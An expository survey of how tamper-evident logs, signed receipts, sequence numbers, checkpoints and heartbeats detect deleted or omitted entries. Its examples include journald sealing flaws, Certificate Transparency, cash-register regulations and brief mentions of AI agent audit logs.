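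Avizheh and colleagues proved that no scheme can stop such an insider if the verifier has only her own secret key to rely on. Their design therefore adds a small protected memory, which the intruder can read only once he has taken over the machine. It holds a fast key that changes with every entry and a slow key that changes at random intervals. A crash can explain damage to the fast key, which the machine may have been replacing at that moment, but it is a much less plausible explanation for damage to the slow key. If the slow key is intact and has changed since job 8, the log must once have continued past that job. The scheme makes a successful rewind less likely, but an intruder who is lucky with the timing can still succeed. The scheme ran considerably faster than SLiC and leaves the entries readable.

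*Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (Blass and Noubir, 2019) instead makes lost entries recoverable. The recorder mixes each entry into k cells of a table, chosen with a secret that changes as the log grows. If a crash or an intruder damages some cells, the verifier can reconstruct the entries from the others. For a log of n entries, the method can recover up to about √n, or 100 in a log of 10,000. With k = 5, the table takes 12% more space than the entries alone. An intruder therefore gains nothing by faking a crash unless he destroys more than the method can recover.

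### How log sealing failed in Linux

journald, which collects log messages on many Linux systems by default, has an optional feature called sealing. The administrator keeps a verification key on another machine. At the end of each fixed period, such as 15 minutes, journald adds a tag over the new entries and replaces its key. Anything in the current period is exposed, because an intruder has that period's key, but he should not be able to touch earlier periods.

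Dörre and Ottenhues found three ways to defeat it (*Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, 2023). The most serious came from a missing check in the verification tool, which rejected new entries sealed with an old key but accepted old entries sealed with a new one. An intruder could therefore rewrite any past entry and seal it with the current key.

Another flaw in journald allowed truncation. If a period had no log entries, journald moved its key forward but wrote no tag. An intruder could therefore delete the last few sealed periods, and the log would look as if the machine had nothing to record. Dörre and Ottenhues note that such silence is rare unless the machine was asleep, so a careful administrator might notice. They recommend that journald write a tag for every period, including empty ones, and mark the final tag of each period. Before a long sleep, journald could write a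 single tag that records how many periods the machine is about to skip.

The remaining flaw let an intruder hide entries from a reader without changing the entries themselves. journald keeps indexes to quickly find, for example, all messages from services whose names begin with a certain word. The tags did not cover all of these indexes, and the tool did not fully check them. An intruder could therefore alter an index so that a filtered search skipped entries still in the file. An inspector who relies on filtered views should verify the log and then read it with software that ignores the stored indexes.

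In all three cases, the underlying cryptography was sound but journald used it incorrectly. Dörre and Ottenhues describe these errors as falling between theory and practice.

### Sealing entries fast enough

A busy server can record a very large number of system calls (requests from programs to the operating system) every second, so many loggers queue entries and process them later. An intruder who gains full control quickly enough can remove the record of the break-in from the queue before the logger signs it.

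Custos, a 2020 design, kept its signing key in a protected area of the processor, but this didn't protect entries still waiting to be signed. KennyLoggings removed that wait by computing a tag for each entry inside the operating system as soon as the event happens. However, it stores the tags unencrypted beside the entries, so an intruder can delete recent entries and restore an old tag. QuickLog2 returned to a single running tag, which is faster to check but doesn't show where tampering occurred.

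*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in a system called Nitro. Nitro keeps a running tag in memory and occasionally saves an encrypted copy to the log. The recorder erases the encryption secret immediately, so an intruder who finds the saved copy of T_8 cannot read it and put it back. The auditor can decrypt the copy and use it to narrow down where the log was altered.

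| System | Tags it keeps | Can a late intruder cut off the tail? | Can an auditor locate a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier–Kelsey | One per entry | Yes | Yes |
| FssAgg | One running tag | No | No |
| KennyLoggings | One per entry, unencrypted | Yes | Yes |
| QuickLog2 | One running tag | No | No |
| Nitro | One running tag and occasional encrypted copies | No | Roughly |

Nitro gives each processor core its own key and tag, so the cores don't have to wait for each other. It performed 10 to 25 times better than earlier loggers in stress tests, and 2 to 10 times better in realistic workloads. More importantly for completeness, it lost almost no entries, while the other systems lost between 31% and 98% under the same conditions. These losses came from overload, not tampering, but an attacker might be able to cause an overload to hide an event.

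### Checkpoints held by outsiders

A checkpoint needs no secret on the server. The owner can still remove any entries she wrote after the last checkpoint the outsider received, so the interval between checkpoints limits how much can disappear. In a log of ten jobs with a checkpoint after every four, the outsider's latest checkpoint covers the log through job 8, and the owner can drop jobs 9 and 10.

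*Agent Flight Recorder* gives a worked example of what a shorter interval costs. It groups events into batches and publishes one 32-byte hash per batch on a public blockchain, where nobody can withdraw it. The figures below compare Ethereum's main network with a cheaper secondary network built on top of it, for 100,000 events at one event per second.

| Events per checkpoint | Longest exposed period | Checkpoints | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on secondary network |
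|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 100 | $689 | $0.23 |

The dollar amounts depend on assumed network fees, but at any given fee, cutting the interval to a tenth costs ten times as much and exposes a tenth as many events.

Sending checkpoints only after a set number of entries works badly on a quiet system. A server that runs ten jobs a day takes ten days to fill a batch of 100, so the owner can remove more than a week of work before the next checkpoint. It is safer to send a checkpoint after a set number of entries or a set time, whichever comes first. Delivery delays increase the number of recent entries that can be removed undetected. So do outages, during which *Agent Flight Recorder* lets the agent continue without new checkpoints. An owner may also delay a checkpoint deliberately,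 and no one will notice unless someone is monitoring the schedule.

A checkpoint proves that entries are missing but cannot restore them. If the outsider's checkpoint covers ten entries and the owner produces eight, the inspector knows that two are missing but not what they contained. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore requires a copy of the log on another machine to deal with the removal of the newest entries after a break-in. In its tests, batching alone appeared to protect the last event, which a plain chain had left exposed, because the log's 10,000 events filled complete batches of 100. Events in an unfinished batch would not have had that protection.

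Checkpoints can also be kept outside public blockchains. For a company's internal audits, *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends storage that accepts each record once and never overwrites it. If two parties have already agreed on an auditor, a shared public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper than a blockchain. A blockchain is mainly useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust.

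Schneier and Kelsey suggested using other logging machines to detect such removals. Two servers exchange their latest hashes, and each writes the other's hash into its own log. The first server then cannot delete entries covered by its hash undetected unless the second server alters its log too. If many servers exchange hashes regularly, a forger has to compromise more and more of them.

Checkpoints and running tags complement each other. Suppose the outsider's last checkpoint covers job 8 and an intruder breaks in after job 10. No checkpoint covers jobs 9 and 10, but a running tag prevents the intruder from removing them undetected. The owner could still remove them if she had saved T_8, but the checkpoint prevents her from removing job 8 or any earlier job undetected.

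### Witnesses and gossip

A single outsider may lose the checkpoint or help the owner cheat. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) proposes a group of *witnesses*, each of which remembers the last checkpoint it signed. When the owner presents a new checkpoint, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the new log extends the old one. A witness that has signed a checkpoint for ten entries will therefore refuse to sign one for eight. Witnesses don't communicate with one another. The reader collects their signatures and decides how many are enough.

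The number of signatures readers require determines how many witnesses must be dishonest for the owner to show two readers conflicting logs. Suppose there are n witnesses and every reader requires q signatures. The owner needs 2q signatures for the two versions, and an honest witness signs only one of them, so at least 2q − n witnesses must dishonestly sign both. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one dishonest witness is enough. If readers require four signatures, the owner needs three dishonest witnesses, but two offline witnesses can then delay every new checkpoint.

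Witness signatures alone do not show that a checkpoint is recent. After job 10, the owner can show the inspector the checkpoint that the witnesses honestly signed for job 8, and its signatures will still be valid. The inspector has to ask the witnesses directly for the latest checkpoint they signed, or insist on one with a recent date.

In *gossip*, the readers of a log compare the checkpoints they have received. This exposes forks, as well as truncation if any reader has seen a longer version. Meiklejohn and colleagues reported in 2020 that hardly anyone had deployed a gossip protocol, mainly because the proposals required changes to internet infrastructure or coordination among many parties. Witnesses need less coordination, and *Notarized Agents* relies on them to stop the operator of its receipt log from silently replacing the log head.

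### The last entries in recent AI agent logs

*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to protect the memory log of an AI agent that works through many rounds without supervision. Checkpoints cover the log's length as well as its contents, and the system checks the log again at the start of every round. This detects the removal of entries covered by the last checkpoint, but not of entries written since. The design also assumes that the attacker cannot obtain the system's secret key, which is reasonable if the attacker plants malicious text in the agent's inputs, but not if the attacker runs the agent.

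*BioFirewall* can compare its log with a head and an entry count stored elsewhere. The released software includes a connection for sending these to a second party but doesn't provide one. The same administrators control both the log and the program that verifies it, so an organisation that doesn't arrange for an outsider to hold the count cannot detect truncation by its own administrators.

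## What do sequence numbers and receipts reveal?

A gap in a log's numbering reveals a missing entry only if the event was numbered before anyone decided to omit it, by something that person does not control. A receipt is a signed promise from the log's owner to the party that submitted an event, stating that the event is or will be in the log. If the entry never appears, the holder can use the receipt to show that the owner broke the promise. Neither method helps detect the omission of an event that only the log's owner knew about.

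### Who assigns the number

Suppose a scheduler run by another company hands out the jobs on the ten-job server. It numbers each job and signs the number together with the job's details, and the recorder has to copy both into the log. If the recorder leaves out job 7, the numbers jump from 6 to 8.

If the recorder assigns the sequence numbers itself as it writes and skips job 7, job 8 becomes entry 7.

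| Job | Number from the scheduler | Number from the recorder |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 (left out) | none in the log | none in the log |
| 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 |

The scheduler's numbers have a gap, while the recorder's run from 1 to 9 without a break. The hashes and signatures are valid in both logs.

An inspector can't detect every omission from the scheduler's numbers alone. If the recorder leaves out job 10, the last job, the log still runs from 1 to 9 without a gap, so the inspector also has to ask the scheduler for the last number it issued. If the owner starts a job without going through the scheduler, the job gets no number, and leaving it out creates no gap. Without the scheduler's signature, the recorder could also leave out job 7 and renumber jobs 8 to 10 to close the gap.

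Sequence numbers from the recorder still expose entries that disappear after the recorder has written them, for example when an intruder on the network blocks a message on its way to another machine. The intruder cannot change the numbering to hide the loss.

A gap can be harmless. For example, a customer may cancel job 7 after the scheduler has numbered it, or the scheduler may crash before the job starts. If this happens often, inspectors will stop looking into gaps, and an owner can hide a real omission among the harmless ones. It is safer to require an entry for every number, even if the job was cancelled. The scheduler or the customer should sign each cancellation, because otherwise the owner could run a job and record it as cancelled.

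### How signed syslog counts messages

Syslog is a common format for sending log messages to another machine, called the collector. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010; RFC 5848) is a standard that lets the collector detect which messages are missing.

From time to time, the sender issues a *signature block*, a signed message that contains the hashes of up to 99 earlier messages, the number of the first message and a count of the hashes. Suppose the server sends one message per job and then a block with first number 1 and count 10. The collector hashes the messages it received and compares them with the ten hashes in the block. If no message matches the seventh hash, message 7 is missing. The collector can't recover its contents from the hash, but can use the hash to authenticate a copy that turns up later.

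Signature blocks can go missing too. If one block covers messages 1 to 10 and the next starts at 21, the collector can detect that it lacks the hashes for messages 11 to 20. The sender also numbers the blocks and can send each one several times. Messages sent since the last block lack this protection until the next block, a delay that one suggested configuration limits to about five minutes.

A gap in the sequence may mean only that the network lost a message. Kelsey and colleagues advise against the simplest way of sending syslog, which doesn't guarantee delivery, but note that messages can still disappear on a more reliable connection if the receiving side closes it. An attacker can also flood a collector that checks messages as they arrive, so that genuine messages drop out of its queue before their signature block arrives.

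If a machine sends different messages to different collectors but numbers them all in one sequence, each collector constantly sees gaps and can't distinguish a lost message from one meant for someone else. The standard therefore lets the sender divide its messages into as many as 192 groups, each with its own numbering. An inspector who combines logs from several machines also needs a list of the machines that should be reporting, because a machine that never sent anything leaves no gap in the numbering.

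Restarts are a bigger weakness. Message numbers begin again at 1 after each restart, so a separate session number has to increase for the collector to tell the sessions apart. The sender can add one to the old session number or use the current time. Adding one is better for detecting missing sessions, because a log with sessions 4 and 6 must be missing session 5, while two clock times don't show whether there was a session between them. Some senders can't guarantee that the number will increase and have to use 0 every time.

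But the collector can't tell from the session number how long the previous session was. Suppose the server restarts after message 10, and messages 9 and 10 and the block that covers them never arrive. The collector next sees message 1 of the new session and finds no gap. Forcing a restart could therefore help an intruder hide the newest messages, unless the server keeps its count across restarts, for instance in a protected hardware counter.

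Signed syslog covers only messages that reach the signing software. If the server never reports a job, that job gets neither a hash nor a number. The standard allows a separate program to do the signing, but this helps only if the reporting program cannot bypass the signing program.

### A promise that the log can be held to

A customer with a receipt for job 7 doesn't need to rely on the numbering. Certificate Transparency is the largest public system that uses receipts. Browsers use website certificates to check that they have reached the real site, and Certificate Transparency logs list these certificates so that site owners can spot any they never asked for.

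When a certificate authority (an organisation that issues certificates) submits a certificate to a log, the log returns a receipt called a *signed certificate timestamp*, or SCT. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the SCT as the log's promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, the *maximum merge delay*. They set no limit on this delay, but Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, says the convention is 24 hours. The website sends its SCTs to visitors along with the certificate. Browsers can reject a certificate that comes without them, so certificate authorities have a strong reason to request them.

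The delay lets an authority issue a certificate without waiting for the log to store it, but it also gives an attacker time to use a fraudulent one. The log may answer queries with a signed head as old as the maximum delay. Laurie and colleagues therefore calculate that someone could use a wrongly issued certificate for up to twice the delay (48 hours with the conventional delay) before anyone can find it in the log.

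*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) uses the term *omission attack* for a log issuing a receipt for a certificate but never adding the certificate. The receipt holder can detect this by asking for an inclusion proof after the deadline, which the log cannot produce. A missing reply could also be due to a network fault, so it doesn't yet prove that the log omitted the certificate.

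Conclusive evidence of an omission requires the full list of entries under a signed head. Suppose the server's owner gives the customer a signed receipt for job 7 at noon, promising an entry within an hour. At two o'clock, the owner signs a head that covers nine entries. The customer obtains all nine, checks that they produce that head, and finds that job 7 is missing. The receipt and the head contradict each other, and anyone with the owner's public key can confirm that she signed both without trusting the customer.

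Dowling, Günther and colleagues, in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, state the conditions formally. A log has broken its promise if:

t_P + D ≤ t_F and e ∉ E

Here t_P is the time on the receipt, D is the maximum delay, t_F is the time on the signed head, e is the promised entry and E is the full list of entries under that head. They also prove that nobody can frame a log that adds every promised entry on time. A false accuser would have to forge the log's signature or break the hash function by finding a second list of entries with the same head. This protects honest operators and makes an accusation harder to dismiss.

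Dowling and colleagues acknowledge that no cryptography can stop a log from omitting an entry it has promised. The receipt helps prove the omission only if the log later signs a head without the entry. A log could avoid creating this evidence by not signing any more heads, so the rules require it to sign a freshly dated head in every delay period, even if it has nothing new to add. A log could also hide the omission with a fork until readers compare heads.

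### Who checks the receipts?

A receipt can reveal a missing record only if someone looks it up in the log. Every receipt needs this check, though once per certificate is enough. Visitors' browsers hold the receipts, but a browser that asks a log about a certificate reveals which site its user is visiting. Laurie and colleagues would prefer the website to supply the inclusion proof.

By default, Google's Chrome browser selects a small share of connections and looks up a receipt with Google without revealing exactly which one it is checking (DeBlasio, 2023, *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*). If Google should know the receipt but doesn't, Chrome uploads the certificate, its receipts and the site's name. Chrome skips these checks for users who have turned off its Safe Browsing protection.

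According to *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, a sampling rate of 1 in 10,000 has been enough to find receipts for certificates missing from the log, most recently when the Sabre 2025h1 log missed its deadline. A fault like this affects many certificates and many visitors, so even sparse sampling will find it. Sampling gives much less protection to the single victim of a targeted attack. If an attacker uses an unlogged certificate on 100 connections and Chrome samples one in 10,000, the chance that it samples any of them is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%. With 10,000 connections, the chance rises to 63%. The true figures would be lower, because Chrome checks only one of a certificate's receipts, chosen at random.

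Most of the broken promises found so far look like accidents. Besides the six cases in which a log never added a promised certificate, Ayer lists five in which a log missed its deadline, three of them in 2025. In March 2025, the database behind one of DigiCert's logs became overloaded. Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, reported that entries appeared to be missing and recommended retiring the log.

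Retiring a log does little harm to websites, because each certificate carries receipts from several logs. According to *How CT Logs Fail*, a certificate valid for 180 days needs receipts from two logs, and three-year certificates, which browsers no longer accept, needed five. Multiple receipts also make fraud harder, because a dishonest certificate authority would need more than one log's help to hide a certificate.

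### Storing the entry before signing the receipt

Many of these failures happened because the log issued a receipt, which is a promise to add an entry, before it had added the entry. Ayer recommends that a log issue no receipt until it has signed and stored a head that covers the new entry. If storage slows down, submitters then wait, and the log doesn't build up a backlog of promised entries. He estimates that this and his other recommendations, on simpler storage and protection against configuration mistakes, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures he studied.

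Newer log software works this way. Sunlight gathers submissions for up to a second, adds them to the log and only then returns the receipts. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* puts the wait at about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 seconds at most. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, also runs logs, and its *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) describes the effective merge delay as zero. Let's Encrypt found its older logs fragile and expensive, with cloud costs approaching seven figures a year. Aas announced that it would shut them down in February 2026.

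The newer receipts also state the entry's position in the log, which combines the advantages of receipts and numbering. A customer whose receipt lists job 7 as entry 7 can ask for that entry directly. If the owner drops job 7 and moves job 8 into its place, the receipt no longer matches the log.

However, a position doesn't prove that the entry is already public. A log could assign the position, sign the receipt and publish the entry afterwards, as DeBlasio (2025) points out in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*. Chrome therefore still sets a maximum merge delay for logs of the new type, but has set it at one minute instead of a day.

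A log can also decline to issue a receipt. The rules allow it to reject valid certificates temporarily, for example when it is overloaded. On the ten-job server, a customer who gets no receipt for job 7 at least knows she has no guarantee, and she can refuse to pay or take the job elsewhere. But she has nothing signed by the owner to show an inspector. A job the company runs for itself produces no receipt.

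### Receipts between smart devices

Devices can hold receipts for one another. *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) describes a scheme that does this for equipment such as smart locks and factory machines. A trusted *log notary*, which might be the manufacturer or a regulator, issues the receipts.

Suppose a card reader asks a smart lock to open a door. The lock records the event, sends the whole entry to the card reader, and sends only the entry's hash and time to the notary. At the end of each hour, the notary arranges the hashes it has received in a tree ordered by time and publishes the top hash. The card reader then gets an inclusion proof as its receipt for the entry. If someone later wipes the lock's memory, the card reader can still prove that the lock recorded the event.

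An hour is too long to wait at a door for a full receipt, so the notary can issue a partial one after about 3.5 seconds. When the hour ends, it publishes the hashes needed to complete all the partial receipts. A device has to request its receipt before the notary deletes the tree.

Because the notary deletes the tree, it permanently stores only about 8 KB per hour for each device, however many entries there are. It keeps the top hash, plus a short check value for each of 4,096 slices of the hour. If the lock's log no longer matches the top hash, the check values show which slice someone altered, to within a second. An intruder who changes an entry has a 1 in 65,536 chance of leaving that slice's check value the same, but the top hash would still expose the change. In a test, one server processed about 719,000 entries per second.

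The lock may be offline for a while, so the scheme also protects entries that the lock has not yet sent. The lock keeps a running hash that it overwrites after each entry, and it must send a final value at the end of every hour. An intruder who compromises the lock after the door has opened cannot compute the right value for a log that omits that event.

He can still control what the lock records from then on. If he opens the door again and the lock doesn't report it, the notary has nothing to add to the tree. A card reader that took part in the event won't get a receipt, which is a useful warning but weaker evidence than a signed promise. If he opens the lock without the card reader, no other device will detect it. The design also depends entirely on the notary, which could collude with the lock's owner to leave out an entry and withhold the receipt.

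### Cash registers

Cash registers are a good test of these ideas because their owners can profit from omissions. A restaurant that hides some of its cash sales pays less tax. In *electronic sales suppression*, software deletes sales from a register's records after the customers have left, and can renumber the remaining sales so that no gap appears. Tax authorities therefore can't rely on numbers that the register's own software assigns.

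Germany's cash register security ordinance, which took effect in 2020, moves the numbering into a certified security device. The register must open a transaction in the device as soon as a sale begins. The device then assigns the transaction number and the time and signs the record. It also has a signature counter that goes up with every signature. If the owner deletes sale 7, its transaction number is missing from the records. If she starts a sale and abandons it, the device has already signed the start. The transaction number and the signature counter both appear on the customer's receipt, so a tax inspector can buy a coffee, keep the receipt and later look for that sale in the shop's records.

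Austria has required signed receipts since April 2017. Each one includes a value computed from the previous receipt, so deleting a sale breaks the chain. Most also contain an encrypted running total of the register's takings, which the tax authority can decrypt. An inspector with two such receipts from the same register can check how much the shop should have recorded between them.

The Austrian rules also let a shop keep selling when its signing unit fails, but each receipt must note the failure. Once the unit works again, the register must produce a signed receipt for a zero amount to close the outage. This receipt is a *gap marker*, an entry showing that a period passed without normal recording. The shop must also report any outage longer than 48 hours. An owner could fake a failure to hide sales, but this would leave a record of when it happened and how often. The marker can't show whether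 the sales listed for that period are complete.

There is some evidence that better records increase declared sales. The OECD's *Technology Tools to Tackle Tax Evasion and Tax Fraud* (2017) cites Hungary's report that value-added tax revenue in the affected sectors rose by 15% in the first year after the country connected cash registers to the tax authority. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may account for part of the increase.

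A study of São Paulo gives stronger evidence that it matters who checks the receipts. The Brazilian state rewarded customers who asked for a receipt with their taxpayer number on it. Customers could then check online whether the shop had reported the sale, and complain if it had not. Joana Naritomi's *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (2019) found that the programme raised retailers' reported sales by at least 21% over four years. Tax revenue, after subtracting the rewards, rose by 9.3%. The programme achieved this without a new kind of signature, by giving customers a reason to keep their receipts and a way to check them.

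The simplest evasion still works against all of these systems. The owner takes the cash and never enters the sale, so the security device assigns no number and the customer gets no receipt. The customer may agree to this in return for a lower price. When the German rules took effect, a business could also legally avoid the security device by using an open cash box instead of an electronic register. To find unrecorded sales, an inspector has to watch the counter or compare the takings with another figure, such as how much coffee the café bought.

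## What can silence prove, and how do signed heartbeats help?

When a recorder sends nothing for an hour, it may have had nothing to report, the network may have failed, or someone may be suppressing the log. Silence alone can't show which. A heartbeat is a signed message that the recorder sends on a fixed schedule even when it is idle, so idleness can't explain a missing one. A network failure still can, so a missed heartbeat justifies suspicion but doesn't prove wrongdoing.

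### Why silence is ambiguous

Suppose the ten-job server sends the inspector each entry as soon as a job finishes, and nothing arrives between two and five o'clock. Perhaps nobody submitted a job, a cable failed, or the owner ran a job and blocked its entry. The inspector can't tell which from the silence alone. Sequence numbers would expose a blocked entry only once a later entry arrived, and whoever is blocking entries can block the later ones too.

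The same ambiguity made truncation possible in journald, which wrote no tag for an empty period. A heartbeat uses fewer resources than the fixed-rate log entries that Ma and Tsudik considered wasteful, because it doesn't have to go into the log. The recorder only has to sign and send one short message.

### What a heartbeat should contain

A bare "still running" message would tell the inspector very little. A useful heartbeat has five fields, and the recorder signs them together so that nobody can combine parts of different beats:

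beat = Sign(device identity, log head, entry count, time, challenge)

| Field | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Device identity | The owner could use a beat from one server to cover for another that has stopped |
| Log head | The owner could rewrite old entries without changing their number |
| Entry count | The inspector would not know how many entries a shortened log lacks |
| Time | The server's clock could drift unnoticed, making the times in its entries unreliable |
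| Challenge | The owner could have the recorder sign beats in advance |

Each server also needs its own signing key, since with a shared key any server could sign for the others.

The challenge is a random number that the verifier sends shortly before each beat is due. Suppose the beats lack a challenge and the server sends one beat every 10 seconds. On Friday evening, the owner sets the server's clock forward and has the recorder sign all 17,280 beats for the weekend, each stating that the log still has ten entries. She then switches the recorder off and runs unlogged jobs until Monday, while a laptop sends the beats on time with valid signatures. If each beat must include a new challenge, the recorder can't sign the beats in advance, because nobody knows the weekend's random numbers on Friday. It must have signed each beat after the verifier issued the challenge and before the beat arrived.

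The owner could get around this by copying the signing key to the laptop, which could then answer each challenge. The key therefore has to be in hardware that never releases it. Challenges also require messages in both directions, so more messages can be lost. The verifier can still send the same number to every server, because the identity field distinguishes their answers.

If two successive beats have the same head and entry count, the recorder has in effect signed a statement that it wrote nothing in between. The owner can't later produce a log with an extra entry at three o'clock if the beats from that afternoon commit to a log without it. Each beat that arrives is also a checkpoint, which limits truncation to the entries written after it.

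### How many missed beats should raise an alarm?

Networks lose messages, so an alarm after every missed beat would be useless on a large system. Suppose a verifier monitors 100,000 devices, each sending a beat every 10 seconds, and the network loses 1% of beats independently of one another. If the verifier raises an alarm after k missed beats in a row, the expected number of false alarms per day is:

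N × B × (1 − p) × p^k

Here N is the number of devices, B is the number of beats each one sends per day (8,640) and p is the chance of losing a beat. The factor 1 − p is the chance that the beat before a run of missed beats arrived. Including it means each run is counted only once.

| Missed beats before an alarm | Time since the last beat | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 8.6 million |
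| 2 | 20 seconds | 85,536 |
| 3 | 30 seconds | 855 |
| 4 | 40 seconds | 8.6 |
| 5 | 50 seconds | 0.09 |

With a threshold of three, staff would have to investigate 855 false alarms a day and would probably start to ignore them. A threshold of five would reduce that to about one every 12 days, but each alarm would come 20 seconds later. The higher threshold also gives an intruder more time. He can block four beats in a row and restore the connection before the fifth is due, and the verifier will treat the gap as ordinary network loss.

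These figures depend heavily on losses being independent. Real losses tend to come in bursts, because the fault that stopped one beat is often still there 10 seconds later. Suppose the network still loses 1% of beats overall, but each lost beat has a 50% chance of being followed by another loss. The devices then have 4.32 million runs of missed beats a day, averaging two beats each. One run in 16 reaches five beats, which gives 270,000 false alarms a day instead of one every 12 days. An operator should measure how long real interruptions last before choosing a threshold.

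Failures can also affect many devices at once. If a power cut stops 2,000 servers, the verifier gets 2,000 alarms within seconds. Grouping them into one incident makes them manageable, but it also helps an intruder who caused the outage in order to suppress one server's log. After an outage, the verifier should check that each server's log extends the last head that server sent, and should not close the incident just because most servers are back.

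A second connection, such as a mobile network, helps if it fails for different reasons from the first, so a second cable in the same trench would add little.

### Protecting an alert during a break-in

Security software might detect a break-in and queue an alert, but the intruder's malware may need only a few seconds to delete the alert before it is sent. *PillarBox* (Bowers, Hart and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that protects alerts waiting on a machine the intruder already controls.

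PillarBox encrypts each alert and puts it in a buffer of fixed size. It uses forward-secure keys, so an intruder who later takes over the machine can't read the alert or replace it with a harmless one. The machine sends the whole buffer on a schedule, even when it contains nothing new. This serves as a heartbeat and hides the alerts from anyone watching the network, because a buffer with an alert looks the same as one without. Bowers and colleagues call this property stealth. Without it, an intruder could learn which actions set off alerts and avoid them.

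Because the machine sends the buffer repeatedly, an alert can survive the loss of one transmission. The receiving server checks for gaps in the message numbers. Suppose the buffer holds 100 messages and the machine has produced 130 since the last transmission that arrived. The newest 100 have overwritten the oldest 30, and the server can detect from the numbers that 30 are missing. An intruder can therefore destroy an earlier alert by flooding the buffer with trivial messages, but the server will detect that messages were lost.

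The intruder can also stop the transmissions or wipe the buffer. The server then detects a problem with the machine but doesn't receive the alert's contents. PillarBox also guarantees nothing about events after the takeover, when the intruder controls the software that generates alerts and can keep sending buffers that show nothing unusual. It is useful mainly for protecting the alert about the break-in itself, if that alert enters the buffer before the intruder gains control. In experiments with attacks on the alerting software, Bowers and colleagues found that PillarBox could secure such alerts. They also judged its overhead minimal, based on measurements on individual machines and data from a large enterprise.

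### CloudTrail's hourly digests

CloudTrail, a service from Amazon's cloud division, has offered something close to a heartbeat since 2015. According to Amazon's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, customers can have the service deliver a signed digest file every hour. Each digest lists the log files delivered in the past hour with a hash of each, and includes the previous digest's signature, so the digests form a chain.

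CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour without log files. In a sample report from AWS, the digest for the hour ending at 08:17 is valid and has no log files under it. Mundru's *AWS CloudTrail Update*, published when the feature launched, includes another sample with 43 valid digests but only 31 log files, so at least 12 digests covered an hour with none. A customer can therefore distinguish a quiet hour, which leaves an empty digest, from an hour whose records have disappeared. AWS tells customers that they can "assert positively" that no log files arrived in a given period.

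An empty digest doesn't prove that nothing happened in the account that hour, because it covers only the kinds of activity the customer told CloudTrail to record. Log files can also arrive late. AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files* gives an average delay of about five minutes after a request but doesn't guarantee it, so a request made just before the hour ends may appear in the next digest.

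AWS's validation tool checks the chain backwards from the newest digest in the chosen period. If a digest in the middle is missing or invalid, the tool reports the time range it can't validate. The newest digests have less protection because no later digest refers to them. If an intruder deletes the last three, the customer has to notice that the chain ends three hours early. The tool's output shows both the period requested and the period for which it found results, so the customer can compare them.

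The summary at the end of the output can mislead a hurried reader. In the AWS sample that includes the empty hour, another digest fails its signature check, so the tool can't check the log files listed in that digest. The last line still reports that 63 of 63 log files are valid, because it counts only the files the tool could check.

The digests also lack a challenge. According to AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation*, the signature covers the end time, the file's location, a hash of its contents and the previous signature. So Amazon could in principle sign an empty digest before the hour was over, or much later. This would matter in a dispute with Amazon, but it hardly matters to a customer who suspects one of her own employees, because the employee doesn't have Amazon's key.

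### Suspicion and proof

Suppose the ten-job server misses five heartbeats and the alarm is genuine. The inspector knows that the server did not deliver messages it should have. But she can't prove this to anyone else, because a missing message leaves no signature to check.

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) applies this distinction in a system where computers run by different organisations audit one another. Each computer keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives, and a group of other computers, its witnesses, checks that log. The system marks a computer as *exposed* if someone has proof that it broke the rules, such as two contradictory signed log heads, and as *suspected* if it has only failed to respond.

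A computer that gets no reply sends its unanswered message to the silent computer's witnesses, which forward it to that computer. If they get no reply either, they report the computer as suspected, and other computers can refuse to deal with it until it answers. A late answer removes the suspicion, so a computer that was silent because of a broken connection can clear itself.

The witnesses pass on only requests that an honest computer could answer. In an audit, for example, the request contains two heads that the computer signed. If the ten-job server signed heads after jobs 6 and 10, it must have had the entries in between, so the witnesses can ask for them without relying on the accuser's word. An honest server that has since lost its disk would also fail this test, so failing to produce the entries doesn't prove bad intent.

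Haeberlen and colleagues prove that their system never exposes an honest computer or leaves one under suspicion forever. The proof assumes messages between honest computers eventually arrive if the sender keeps trying. Detection also requires at least one honest witness for every dishonest computer. The strongest version suits systems of a few hundred computers, because the number of messages grows with the square of the system's size. A version that accepts a small chance of missing a fault works for much larger systems.

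Two years later, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov formalized the distinction in *The Fault Detection Problem*. A *commission fault* occurs when a computer sends messages that no correct computer would send, and those messages are enough to prove the fault. An *omission fault* occurs when a computer fails to send a message it should have sent. In a network with no limit on delays, other computers can't establish that the message was never sent, because it may still be on its way.

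Omission faults also take more messages to detect than commission faults. If up to f computers may be faulty, detecting commission faults takes f + 2 messages for each message in the original system in the worst case, and detecting omission faults takes 3f + 4. For f = 10, that is 12 messages versus 34. The gap widens if all honest computers must agree on whom to blame and at least half of the computers may be faulty. Among 100 computers, 50 of them possibly faulty, a commission fault then takes 52 messages and an omission fault 9,801. Any suspicion may prove groundless when a late message arrives, and all the honest computers must then withdraw it together.

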